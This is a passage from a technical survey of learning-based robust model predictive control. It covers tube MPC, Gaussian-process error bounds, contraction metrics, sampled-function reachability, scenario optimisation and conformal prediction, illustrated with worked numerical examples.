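The constraints are now slightly looser, because the state that was $i+1$ steps ahead is now $i$ steps ahead and its margin falls from $r_{i+1}$ to $r_i$. This difference equals $0.05 \times 0.5^i$, the largest shift that the error $d$ can cause at that step, so the shifted state still satisfies its constraint. The same argument works for the actions, with the margins and shifts multiplied by 0.7.

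The new plan still needs a final step. Its second-to-last state, $z'_{N-1}$, lies in the terminal set with a margin of $r_{N-1}$. Appending the backup action $-0.7\,z'_{N-1}$ makes the last state half of $z'_{N-1}$. This last state must lie in the terminal set with a margin of $r_N = 0.5\,r_{N-1} + 0.05$, and it does because the backup controller keeps every state in the set inside it, even after an error of 0.05. The new problem therefore has at least one valid plan, and by induction so does every later one.

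The argument requires that the error bound hold at every step and that the model and the bound stay the same from one plan to the next. Recent work on learned models still relies on this argument. For example, *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) proves recursive feasibility by the same induction.

### One model for safety and another for performance

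The simplest way to combine this proof with learning is to keep the learned model out of the proof. In *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) write the true system as $Ax + Bu + g(x,u)$ and assume that the residual $g$ lies in a known bounded set $\mathcal{W}$ for all allowed states and actions. For each candidate action sequence, their controller checks the constraints with a fixed linear model, $Ax+Bu$, and predicts the cost with a learned model that adds the current estimate of $g$.

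The tube belongs to the fixed model. With feedback gain $K$, its cross-section after $i$ steps is

$$\mathcal{R}_i = \mathcal{W} \oplus (A+BK)\mathcal{W} \oplus \dots \oplus (A+BK)^{i-1}\mathcal{W},$$

where $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. In the scalar example this is $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.05 + \dots$, the radius from before. The proof also carries over, and the learned model does not appear in it. Engineers can use any learning method and update the model whenever they like. If the model is bad, the controller may choose inefficient actions, but it will not break a constraint.

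Aswani and colleagues tested this on a real quadrotor by deliberately making its learning algorithm unstable, and the controller still kept it from crashing into the ground. When the algorithm worked normally, the quadrotor overshot its targets less than under linear MPC and could catch ping-pong balls.

The drawback is that the safety margins never shrink. Aswani and colleagues prove that, given sufficiently varied data, the actions converge to those of a controller that uses the true dynamics, but that controller is subject to the same tightened constraints. If $\mathcal{W}$ is large, the car in the earlier examples will stay far from the wall however accurately the model of its brakes has been learned, and the terminal set may even be empty.

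Aswani and colleagues' simulation of a jet-engine compressor shows how hard it can be to find $\mathcal{W}$. Their learning-based controller reached its operating point faster than linear MPC and performed about as well as MPC with the full nonlinear model. It took 0.9 seconds to compute each step, against 0.3 for linear MPC and 0.4 for nonlinear MPC. They argue that, in exchange for the extra time, the engineer does not have to model the nonlinearities. Yet they derived $\mathcal{W}$ from the true nonlinear equations and added a subjectively chosen safety margin.

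Moving the learned model into the constraints reduces the margins only if the model has its own, tighter error bound, such as the GP bounds of the previous section. Suppose we know only that the true residual and the learned correction in the scalar example both lie within 0.05 of zero. They could then differ by 0.1, which would double the tube's radius.

### How an update can invalidate the old plan

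When the constraints depend on the learned model, each model update changes the constraints that the shifted plan has to satisfy. Suppose the first GP gives the residual at some state a mean of 0 and an interval from $-0.05$ to $0.05$. After more data, the updated GP gives a mean of $0.03$ and an interval from $-0.01$ to $0.07$. The new interval is narrower, but it includes values between $0.05$ and $0.07$ that the old tube did not allow for.

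The new mean causes a second problem. It adds 0.03 to every predicted step, and because the system amplifies deviations, this shifts the state predicted under the old planned actions by 0.78 after ten steps. The old plan may then violate a constraint in the new prediction, even though the only change is that the controller has more information.

Both problems are easier to solve if the uncertainty consists of a few unknown parameters, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. Each measurement rules out the parameter values that would have required a disturbance larger than the known limit, so the set of values the controller has to consider can only shrink. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) updates an unknown linear model in this way. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) also updates the feedback gain and computes it together with the tube so that each new tube lies inside the last.

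A GP has no such finite list of parameters. According to Dubied and colleagues, earlier GP controllers either lost recursive feasibility when they updated the model or updated it only after an additional feasibility check.

### A tube described by one number

Dubied and colleagues extend the method for unknown parameters in *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022) to GPs. A contraction metric measures the distance between states and is chosen so that a suitable feedback law makes any two trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least $\rho$. For nonlinear systems, it plays the role of the factor 0.5 in the scalar example. The tube consists of all states within a distance $\delta$ of the planned one, so a single number describes its size. A general ellipsoid for a quadrotor with six state variables would need 21 numbers.

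The size changes along the plan according to

$$\dot\delta = -(\rho - L_G)\,\delta + G_M\,w(z) + E_M .$$

The term $w(z) = \beta\sigma(z)$ is the GP's error bound at the planned state, $E_M$ covers outside disturbances such as wind, and $G_M$ converts the model error into the new distance. The residual at the true state differs from the residual at the planned state, and $L_G$ accounts for this difference with a limit on the slope of $g$. The tube settles at a finite size if $\rho$ is larger than $L_G$, but it grows exponentially despite the feedback if the residual changes so steeply that $L_G$ exceeds $\rho$.

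This is the continuous-time counterpart of $r_{i+1} = 0.5\,r_i + 0.05$, except that the error term depends on where the plan goes. The optimiser computes $\delta$ together with the trajectory, and can keep the tube narrow by routing the plan through regions with plenty of data. Each constraint gets a margin proportional to $\delta$. In the simplest terminal set, the planned state rests at the target, where the tube no longer grows and is small enough to satisfy the constraints.

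The controller learns during operation by training a new GP after each measurement. It keeps the earlier GPs so that it can intersect their error bands. In the numerical example above, the intersection runs from $-0.01$ to 0.05. The largest possible error relative to the old mean of 0 is still 0.05, so the old tube remains valid. The largest possible error is 0.04 relative to the new mean and 0.03 relative to the intersection's midpoint of 0.02.

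The controller does not have to commit to any one of these predictions. It uses a weighted sum of the GP means,

$$\bar g(z) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mu_i(z),$$

and optimises the weights $\lambda_i$ along with the actions. Giving the newest GP a weight of zero reproduces the old prediction exactly. The shifted plan thus keeps its trajectory, its tube can only be narrower than before, and the proof of recursive feasibility goes through. The controller discards an earlier GP once it has no weight in the plan and does not determine the error bound. With at least the chosen probability, the system satisfies its constraints at all times and the planned trajectory converges to the target.

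Dubied and colleagues compared this controller with a version that never updated its GP, using a simulated quadrotor flying over a hill. The GP started with 52 measurements and was least certain near the hill. With learning in flight, the quadrotor reached the terminal set 6% sooner and its tracking cost was 9% lower. These gains are modest for an experiment whose error bound used a fixed $\beta$ and slope limits from the true function.

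The computation is also slow. On a laptop, one solver iteration took 89.1 ms with online learning and 51.2 ms without it, and most of that time was spent evaluating GPs. A control step lasts 150 ms, so only one iteration with online learning would fit in real time, while the simulation allowed up to 50.

The contraction metric made a much larger difference than the online updates. Dubied and colleagues also computed the ellipsoidal tube of Koller and colleagues, which relies on linearised dynamics. Linearisation errors accumulated and made that tube diverge after about one second, whereas the new tube stayed bounded over the full 7.5-second horizon.

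Finding a contraction metric took 5.5 minutes of offline computation. For some systems the search has no solution, so the method does not apply to them. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* instead assumes only a controller that stabilises the system inside the terminal set, which is generally easier to find.

### Computing the feedback along with the plan

A contraction metric has to work throughout the allowed region, including states the plan never reaches. In *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead compute a new feedback law for each trajectory. They linearise the dynamics along the plan, bound the linearisation error within the current tube, and treat that error as an additional disturbance. The solver alternates between improving the plan and improving the feedback that keeps the tube narrow.

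On a simulated planar quadrotor among obstacles, this tube covered 91% less area than that of the 2022 contraction-metric method, and the quadrotor could take a more direct route. A tube can also stay bounded when the dynamics are linearised, as it did in another test over a plan of 7,500 steps.

A tube computed without the linearisation error is narrower, but trajectories can leave it. Fang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a T-shaped object moves when a robot pushes it. When they included the error, the tube was about twice as wide and contained all simulated trajectories, some of which had left the narrower tube. The bound covers the error from linearising the network but not the difference between the network and the real object, for which Fang and colleagues refer to tubes calibrated by conformal prediction.

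All the tubes so far are computed as if the model's uncertainty will stay the same throughout the plan, which can be needlessly cautious. In the scalar example, a constant error of 0.05 pushes the state to the edge of the tube, but if there is no noise, a controller could measure that error after one step and cancel it. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) includes such future learning in the plan for systems with unknown parameters. The future measurements are unknown, but the controller can calculate the minimum amount by which they will narrow the range of possible parameters, using only a given trajectory and the disturbance limits.

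In simulations of a car with two unknown parameters, this reduced the volume of the position tube to 18–53% of its size without learning, depending on how the parameters entered the dynamics. When Srinivasan and colleagues rewarded the planner for gathering information, a simulated quadrotor climbed to a height with weaker disturbances, where it could estimate the wind more accurately.

Their solver runs on a graphics processor and is fast enough for real-time use. On a planar quadrotor with 50 ms control steps, it took a median of 5.46 ms per step, compared with 887 ms for the contraction-metric method. The task was easy in one respect, because the unknown mass parameter could differ from its initial estimate by only 1%. In 15 flights of a small real drone, the initial estimate of the thrust parameter was about 10% too high. The drone lost height at first, recovered as the estimate converged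 after about half a second, and reached its goal.

Srinivasan and colleagues also simulated a four-legged robot with 61 state variables and unknown damping in eight joints. They deliberately made the model error larger than the disturbance limits allowed, so the guarantee did not apply. The robot succeeded in 38 of 40 runs with learning and stayed stable in 24 of 40 without it.

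## Predicting several steps ahead with Gaussian-process models

To keep a whole plan within the constraints, a controller needs to know how uncertain the state will be at every planned step. For the first step, the controller has measured the current state and chosen the action, so the GP gives a mean and a standard deviation for the next state $x_1$. To predict $x_2$, the controller has to evaluate the GP at $x_1$, which is uncertain. Contraction tubes avoid this problem by evaluating the GP only at planned states and using a slope limit to account for the difference between planned and actual states. Other methods approximate the distribution of the state, enclose the state in ellipsoids, predict each future step directly, or simulate many possible versions of the dynamics.

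### Why the predictions stop being Gaussian

For each possible value of $x_1$, the GP gives a normal distribution for $x_2$. The distribution of $x_2$ is a mixture of all of these, weighted by the probability of each $x_1$:

$$p(x_2) = \int p(x_2 \mid x_1)\, p(x_1)\, dx_1 .$$

The normal distributions in the mixture have different widths, and their centres follow the GP's mean, which is usually curved. The mixture is therefore generally not normal, and the integral has no exact formula. Scampicchio and colleagues give an example where a normally distributed input produces an output with two peaks.

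Approximating the predicted state with a normal distribution can understate the risk of violating a constraint, even when the mean and standard deviation are exact. Suppose the predicted next state is $x^2$, with negligible added uncertainty, and the current state $x$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The next state then has mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.35. A normal distribution with these values would exceed 1.07 with probability 1%, but the actual probability is 3.8%. A planner that used the normal distribution to enforce a limit of 1.07 would therefore violate it almost four times as often as allowed.

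### Approximating every state as Gaussian

The most common approach is to accept this error. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, treat the state, the action and the residual as jointly Gaussian at every step, so the controller only has to propagate a mean and a variance through the plan. This reduces computation but gives up strict guarantees.

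They compare three ways of updating the variance. The cheapest evaluates the GP at the mean of the state and ignores the spread around it. Linearisation also takes into account the slope of the GP's mean. For a system with one state, let $a$ be the factor by which the known model multiplies a deviation, $m$ the slope of the GP's mean, and $s_i$ the standard deviation of the state after $i$ steps. The two updates are

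$$s_{i+1}^2 = a^2 s_i^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_w^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{i+1}^2 = (a+m)^2 s_i^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_w^2 .$$

Suppose $a = 1.2$ and the GP has learned a friction force with $m = -0.4$. Friction reduces deviations, so the correct factor is 0.8, but the method that needs the least computation still uses 1.2 and predicts far too much uncertainty. If $m$ were $+0.4$, the correct factor would be 1.6 and the same method would predict too little uncertainty.

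Moment matching computes the exact mean and variance of the next state, assuming that the current state is Gaussian. It has a closed form for some kernels, including the squared-exponential. In the $x^2$ example, linearisation wrongly predicts a next state of exactly 0 because the slope at $x=0$ is zero. Moment matching finds the correct mean of 0.25 and standard deviation of 0.35, but still misjudges the tail. Hewing and colleagues note that the two methods usually give similar results when the GP's mean and variance curve little over the likely inputs, and they use linearisation in their experiments.

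The controller then tightens each constraint by a multiple of the predicted standard deviation $s_i$. If a position must stay below $b$ and the multiplier is 2, the predicted mean must stay below $b - 2s_i$. Under the Gaussian approximation, this allows a 2.3% chance of violation at each step.

The updates also introduce error by adding the GP's variance at each step as if the model error were drawn afresh. The residual is one fixed function, so its errors persist. For example, if a system's state changes at each step only by an unknown constant push with standard deviation $\sigma$, ten pushes add up in the same direction and the state's standard deviation is $10\sigma$. Adding ten independent variances gives only $\sqrt{10}\,\sigma \approx 3.2\sigma$. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this independence assumption can severely degrade the uncertainty estimate, depending on the kind of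 uncertainty.

### Racing a miniature car

Hewing and colleagues tested their controller on remote-controlled miniature cars, which had to drive round a track as fast as possible without touching its edges. The controller replanned every 20 ms, with a horizon of 30 steps. Its known model was a poorly tuned standard car model. The GP learned only the errors in the two velocities and the turning rate, since the position follows from these by geometry.

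The researchers first ran the car for 20 laps using only the known model. It drove erratically and hit the track boundaries several times, though not hard. They then trained the GP on 325 data points from these laps and ran another 20 laps with it. To save computation time, the controller approximated the GP using ten points along the previous planned path, which kept the approximation accurate where the car was about to drive.

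| | Known model only | With GP |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Best lap time | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans computed within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The car drove much more consistently with the GP, and most of the recurring mistakes disappeared. Hewing and colleagues attribute this both to the better model and to the caution added by the uncertainty estimate. They did not test a controller that used the GP's mean without the safety margins, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

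The margins were also small. The controller tightened the track limits only for the first 20 of the 30 planned steps. It computed the margin from an ellipse that contains only about 39% of a two-dimensional normal distribution. Hewing and colleagues replaced the ellipse with the circle around it, which contains somewhat more, but the margin was still far too small to make leaving the track unlikely under the model. The results therefore show that a modest margin and a much better model can work well together on a real car, but they provide little evidence about whether the predicted probabilities were correct.

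### Ellipsoids that contain the state

Koller and colleagues predict a set of possible states instead of a distribution. Their controller, SafeMPC, computes an ellipsoid for each future step that contains the true state as long as the GP's error bound holds. Starting from the measured state, each step linearises the known model at the centre of the current ellipsoid, uses the GP's prediction at that centre for the residual, and enlarges the resulting ellipsoid to cover the errors from both approximations.

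With a single state, the ellipsoid is an interval of radius $r_i$, and the calculation becomes

$$r_{i+1} = |a|\,r_i + \beta\sigma + L_g\,r_i + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\nabla f}\,r_i^2 .$$

The term $\beta\sigma$ is the GP's error bound at the centre. A limit $L_g$ on the slope of the residual extends this bound to the rest of the interval, as in the contraction tube. The last term accounts for the curvature of the known model, whose slope changes at a rate of at most $L_{\nabla f}$.

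The squared term can make the interval grow without limit even when the known model reduces deviations. For $a = 0.5$, $L_g = 0.3$ and $L_{\nabla f} = 1$, the radius settles at about 0.06 if the error bound is 0.01, but if the bound is 0.05, it passes 1 after 17 steps and 4 after 20. A GP with too little data can therefore have an error bound large enough to make long plans impossible.

The sets are even larger for systems with several states. The error bounds form a box, which the method encloses in an ellipsoid. It then adds this ellipsoid to the one from the linearised model. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the method encloses the sum in a third ellipsoid. SafeMPC reduces the growth by including a feedback rule in the prediction, as tube MPC does.

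A second version of the calculation also linearises the GP's mean, which can give smaller ellipsoids. Instead of a separate estimate of $L_g$, the slope limit of the unknown residual, it uses limits on the GP's mean and standard deviation, which an engineer can compute from the fitted model. The guarantee still depends on the error bound.

The resulting guarantee holds over the whole run with the chosen probability, but only for systems without random disturbances, because Koller and colleagues model the dynamics as deterministic.

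### What the guarantee costs in practice

Every SafeMPC plan must end in a known safe set, so the horizon affects how far the system can explore. Koller and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, where the controller had to collect informative measurements while always being able to return to a region around the upright position. With a horizon of one step, it could barely leave that region. Longer horizons let it go further, but also made the last ellipsoid larger and harder to fit into the safe set. Among horizons from 1 to 5, the controller collected the most information with a horizon of 4. With a horizon of 5, the predicted uncertainty was too large for effective exploration while the GP still had little data.

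Koller and colleagues also compared SafeMPC with cautious MPC, using their own implementation of chance constraints with Gaussian predictions. A simulated cart had to balance a pole while moving to a target near the end of a rail. An attempt failed if the cart ran past the end of the rail or the pole fell. Each controller learned over eight attempts of 50 steps, and they repeated this six times. SafeMPC planned two steps ahead with ellipsoids for safety and up to 15 steps ahead with Gaussian predictions for the task. Both plans had to start with the same action.

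| Horizon for the task | Cautious MPC: failed attempts | Cautious MPC: cost | SafeMPC: failed attempts | SafeMPC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 281.88 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164.26 | 0% | 661.04 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153.16 | 0% | 163.42 |

The costs measure the distance from the target during the final attempt, averaged over successful runs only, so the figures for cautious MPC leave out its worst runs. SafeMPC never failed, but it performed the task much worse than cautious MPC with horizons of 5 and 10, and its cost came close only with a horizon of 15.

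Koller and colleagues attribute cautious MPC's failures in the table to a short horizon or the lack of a fallback plan, not to its Gaussian approximation. With a horizon of 5, it did not plan far enough ahead to detect that an action would lead to failure. With a horizon of 15, it often seemed unable to find a valid plan and had nothing to fall back on. SafeMPC addressed the first problem with a terminal set and the second with a stored fallback plan. Cautious MPC might have failed much less often with the same two additions.

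SafeMPC also had an advantage because its backup controller came from a linearised version of the true system, which an engineer with a real cart would not have. The experiments also used a fixed $\beta$ of 2 instead of one computed from a norm bound.

### A separate model for each future step

Both approaches so far feed one uncertain prediction into the next. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and colleagues (2020), in *KPC*, avoid this by learning a separate model for each future step. Their method, Kernel Predictive Control, predicts the state after $t$ steps directly from the current state and the planned actions:

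$$x_t \approx F_t(x_0, u_0, \dots, u_{t-1}) .$$

All of these inputs are known when the controller plans, so the uncertainty does not have to pass through a nonlinear function. A kernel error bound for data with bounded noise gives an interval for each component of the state, and these intervals form a box around each prediction. If the bound's assumptions hold, the true state lies in the box with certainty. The controller requires every box to satisfy the constraints and the last one to lie in the safe set.

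Multi-step models make prediction easier but are harder to learn. For a system with two state variables and one action, a model that predicts the fourth step has six inputs, the two initial state values and four actions, and must learn the combined effect of four steps of the dynamics. Training it also requires recordings of four consecutive steps. Scampicchio and colleagues note that a one-step model is easier to train, needs less data and works for any horizon, which explains why most GP controllers use one. Kernel Predictive Control also needs an upper bound on the norm of each multi-step function, and these norms are even harder to relate to physical knowledge than the norm of a one-step residual.

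Maddalena and colleagues tested short horizons in simulation. For a chemical reactor with a horizon of three, they used 300, 400 and 500 random data points for the one-, two- and three-step models. For a pendulum with a horizon of four, they used 100 points for each of eight models, one for each state at each step. They computed the norms of the fitted models and enlarged them by a factor of 150% for the reactor and 300% for the pendulum. A controller that applied the constraints only to the nominal predictions exceeded the pendulum's speed limit, while Kernel Predictive Control stayed within it. In the reactor, all the boxes stayed within the constraints, but they tended to be larger towards the end of the horizon.

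The method does not guarantee recursive feasibility. After one step, the three-step model predicts the state that the four-step model predicted before, and the new box may extend beyond the old one. Maddalena and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the old predictions. If the old and new boxes both contain the true state, only their intersection has to satisfy the constraints. The old plan then still satisfies all the intermediate constraints. However, the last box of the new plan has no older box to intersect with, so it may not fit inside the safe set. If there is no new plan, the system can still reach the safe set by following the remaining actions of the old one.

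### Why worst cases at every step overcount

SafeMPC's ellipsoids grow partly because the calculation allows the residual to take its worst value at each step, whatever value it took before. The true residual is one fixed function. Take the system

$$x_{k+1} = -0.8\,x_k + g,$$

which starts at zero, where $g$ is an unknown constant between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. A step-by-step calculation gives the radius $r_{i+1} = 0.8\,r_i + 0.1$, which approaches 0.5. To push the state that far, $g$ would have to switch between $0.1$ and $-0.1$ at every step. With a constant value of $0.1$, the state goes to 0.1, then 0.02, then 0.084, and settles at about 0.056. It never gets further than 0.1 from zero, a fifth of the radius the tube allows for.

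The overcount is usually less extreme when the residual depends on the state, because the residual can then vary along the trajectory. A smooth residual, however, changes little between nearby states. The scalar example used for tubes has no overcount, because a constant error is the worst case there.

The Gaussian updates err in the opposite direction, as the constant-push example showed. A prediction avoids both errors only if it uses the same residual at every step.

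### Sampling whole functions

In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) predict several steps ahead by drawing complete functions from the GP. Each sampled function is one possible version of the residual. The controller simulates the planned actions once with each function and requires all the resulting trajectories to satisfy the constraints.

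A computer cannot store a random function at infinitely many inputs, but simulating a trajectory only requires the values along it. The computer draws a value at the first state and uses it to compute the next state. It then draws each new value from the GP conditioned on the earlier ones, as if they were measurements. If the trajectory returns to an earlier state and action, the residual is therefore the same as before.

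With infinitely many functions, this would cover all the plausible trajectories. For a guarantee with finitely many, at least one sampled function has to lie within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the true residual at every input. Prajapat and colleagues prove that this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of functions satisfies

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-(C_D+\phi(\varepsilon))}\big)} .$$

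The term $e^{-(C_D+\phi(\varepsilon))}$ is a lower limit on the probability that a single sampled function is close enough, and the formula gives the number of samples needed to make it unlikely that all of them miss. The number $\phi(\varepsilon)$ describes how rarely a random function stays within $\varepsilon$ of the GP's mean everywhere, and it grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The number $C_D$, which comes from the data and the assumed norm bound $B$, limits how far the true residual can lie from the GP's mean. Half of $\delta$ covers the chance that this limit is wrong.

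For $\delta = 0.01$, the number of functions required is 104 when the exponent $C_D + \phi(\varepsilon)$ is 3, 2,135 when it is 6, about 117,000 when it is 10, and about 17 million when it is 15. If the system has several unknown residuals, their exponents add up, so three residuals with exponents of 3 give a total of 9, which requires about 43,000 functions.

The number of functions is also very sensitive to the norm bound $B$. When the noise has a known limit, $C_D$ contains the term $B^2/2$, so raising $B$ from 5 to 6 adds 5.5 to the exponent and multiplies the number of functions by about 245. An engineer who chooses a generous bound to be safe may need more functions than any computer can handle.

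The theorem makes the same norm assumption about the true residual as the usual error bounds do, and does not assume that the residual is a random draw from the GP. The random functions are used only to cover the possible residuals.

Around each simulated trajectory, the method adds a ball for the remaining error. If $L$ limits the factor by which the dynamics can enlarge a deviation, and noise and tolerance together contribute at most $\bar\varepsilon$ per step, the radius after $k$ steps is

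$$\bar\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}) .$$

This again assumes the worst case at each step, but only for the small error that the samples do not capture. The balls still grow exponentially when $L$ is above 1, so the method works best with feedback that keeps $L$ close to or below 1.

### Discarding functions that the measurements rule out

Sampling makes recursive feasibility harder to prove. Suppose one sampled function predicts that the car will drift left, but the car does not drift. At the next step, the controller simulates this function from the newly measured position, and the predicted trajectory may now violate a constraint. The old plan would then fail because of a function that the measurement has shown to be wrong.

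Prajapat and colleagues solve this by discarding such functions. After each step, the controller simulates every function again from the measured state, using the remaining actions of the old plan, and compares the result with that function's earlier prediction. If a function is within $\varepsilon$ of the true residual, its prediction for the state $i$ steps ahead can change by at most a known amount $c_i$, which depends on $L$, the noise limit and $\varepsilon$. If the change exceeds $c_i$ at any step, the function cannot be within $\varepsilon$ of the true residual, and the controller removes it permanently.

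Every remaining trajectory has therefore moved by at most $c_i$, and the constraint margins are large enough to allow for this shift. The old plan stays valid when extended by one backup action that keeps all the sampled systems in the terminal set. Since the controller never removes a function that is close to the true residual, the original probability of $1-\delta$ applies to the whole run.

### From a lane change to a pendulum

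Prajapat and colleagues compared their sets with SafeMPC's ellipsoids in a simulated lane change. They chose the steering and acceleration in advance using the true dynamics, then computed where the car could end up according to a GP trained on 45 noise-free measurements. The ellipsoids grew exponentially. They were extremely conservative after 14 steps, or 0.84 seconds, and too large to compute for longer horizons. The sampled sets remained usable over all 51 steps, about three seconds.

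They computed the sampled sets with 200, 20,000 and 20 million functions. More functions allow a smaller tolerance $\varepsilon$ and so smaller balls, and with enough functions the set fitted within the lane limits. But beyond a certain number of functions, the tolerance improved little. The noise limit in this test was only one millionth, so the comparison mostly measures how the methods handle model error. With substantial noise, the balls would be larger and the advantage smaller.

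The second simulation used the method to control a pendulum, with a GP trained on 36 measurements. For a tolerance of 0.002 and a guarantee of 99.9%, 70 functions were enough. This number comes from a version of the formula that assumes the noise has a known limit and replaces $\delta/2$ with $\delta$. It corresponds to an exponent of only about 2.4. The controller brought the pendulum upright without violating any constraints.

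The method was too slow for real-time control. One optimiser iteration took about 105 ms, even with the sampling on a powerful graphics card, while a control step lasted 15 ms. The pendulum has only two states and one unknown residual, so a more complex robot would probably need many more functions and more time for each.

The number 70 also relies on an estimate. Prajapat and colleagues estimated $\phi(\varepsilon)$ by drawing functions from the GP and counting how many stayed within $\varepsilon$ of its mean. They did not calculate it from theory, where the known upper limits contain unspecified constants. If the count overestimates the probability of staying within $\varepsilon$, 70 functions are too few for the stated guarantee, and the controller's behaviour would not necessarily reveal the error.

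## Chance constraints from scenarios and conformal prediction

The GP bounds require a limit on the unknown residual, such as a bound on its norm or slope, that engineers can rarely establish. The scenario approach and conformal prediction do not need such a limit. The scenario approach requires a plan to satisfy the constraints for many sampled disturbances, while conformal prediction sets the safety margin from past prediction errors. Their probability guarantees depend on the number of samples and hold for any distribution. However, the samples must come from the same distribution as the errors that occur during control, and the controller's actions affect those errors.

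### Planning against sampled scenarios

Suppose the disturbance is random and a plan is allowed to violate the constraints with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The planner draws $N$ independent samples of the disturbance, called scenarios, and looks for the plan that minimizes the objective while satisfying the constraints for all of them. This plan can still violate the constraints for a new scenario, with a probability $V$ that depends on the samples drawn.

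In the simplest case, the planner only chooses how far from a wall to stop. The smallest margin that covers all $N$ sampled stopping errors is the largest of those errors, so the planner uses that. The probability $V$ that a new error exceeds this margin is greater than $\varepsilon$ only if none of the samples falls in the worst $\varepsilon$ of cases, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 100 samples, this is 0.6%.

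One sample determines the margin here, and removing any of the others would change nothing. In a convex problem with $d$ decision variables, at most $d$ scenarios determine the solution in this way. They are called support scenarios. The probability that $V$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ is then at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

and this stays below a chosen $\eta$ if

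$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + d\Big).$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\eta = 10^{-6}$ and $d = 10$, the second formula gives 953 scenarios, while solving the first one numerically gives 643. $\eta$ is the risk of drawing a misleading set of samples, and reducing it to $10^{-9}$ raises the second formula's result only to 1,229. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of scenarios. Longer plans also need more scenarios, because every planned action is a decision variable. With the original $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$, a plan of 20 steps with two actions each has $d = 40$ and needs 2,153 scenarios by the second formula.

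### Non-convex problems and unrepresentative scenarios

In a convex problem, the average of two valid plans is also valid. This is usually not true when there are obstacles, since a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two plans may hit it. It is generally not true with nonlinear learned dynamics either. The number of support scenarios can then be as large as $N$, as Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*. As a result, no choice of $N$ guarantees a given risk in advance in general.

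An engineer can still solve the problem, count the support scenarios, and compute a bound from the count, as *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) does. But counting them may require removing scenarios one at a time and re-solving the non-convex problem after each removal. In addition, the theorem applies to the global optimum, and a solver may find only a local one.

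Gallo and colleagues avoid these difficulties for constraints of the form $g(x) \le b(\omega)$, where the plan $x$ and the disturbance $\omega$ appear on separate sides. For each constraint, only the scenario with the smallest $b$ matters. With $q$ constraints, at most $q$ scenarios therefore determine which plans are allowed, and the resulting bound covers every allowed plan, not only the optimal one. The function $g$ may be non-convex, so it could include a nonlinear prediction. However, the prediction error must not depend on the plan, and a learned model's error usually does.

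The source of the scenarios matters even more than convexity. With scenarios drawn from a learned model, the guarantee holds for that model's distribution, and drawing more of them does not bring the model closer to the real system. The method that samples whole functions from a GP needed a norm bound to connect its samples to the true residual.

Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, draw their scenarios from past prediction errors instead. Their controller predicts by combining segments of recorded trajectories, without fitting a separate model. While it runs, it stores the difference between each predicted and measured output. It then adds randomly chosen stored errors to every step of a new plan and requires all the resulting trajectories to satisfy the constraints. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and a system of two water tanks,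 this method considerably reduced constraint violations.

The guarantee applies to one plan at a time and only to errors drawn from the store. Drawing more scenarios never produces an error larger than the largest one stored. The controller also applies one-step errors throughout the plan, although predictions further ahead are usually less accurate. It has no multi-step errors to use because it replans after every step.

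The formula for $N$ also requires many scenarios here, because $d$ equals the number of recorded segments. With 200 segments, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, it requires 8,553. Zieglmeier and colleagues found that far fewer worked well in their simulations, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

### Intervals from past prediction errors

Split conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into an error bound. The engineer fits the model on one part of the data, runs it on the remaining calibration data, and sorts the $n$ resulting errors from smallest to largest. For a bound that holds with probability $1-\alpha$, the engineer takes the error with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 199 calibration errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 190th smallest.

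The proof uses only the errors' ranks. If the new error is exchangeable with the 199 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 200 errors is equally likely, then it is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. It is therefore among the 190 smallest with probability 190/200, or 95%. This holds for any error distribution and even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model makes the bound wide.

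A plan needs one such bound for each step. By Boole's inequality, the total risk over ten steps is at most 5% if the risk at each step is at most 0.5%. The required rank is then 199, so the bound for each step is the largest of the 199 errors recorded for that step. With an eleventh step, the required rank would rise to 200, and 199 errors would not give a finite bound.

Conformal prediction is closely related to the scenario approach. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, treat the choice of the 190th error as a scenario problem with one variable, in which the engineer discards the nine largest errors and covers the rest. Discarding $r$ out of $m$ scenarios in this kind of problem gives an average violation probability of at most

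$$\frac{r+d}{m+1},$$

which is $(9+1)/200 = 5\%$ here.

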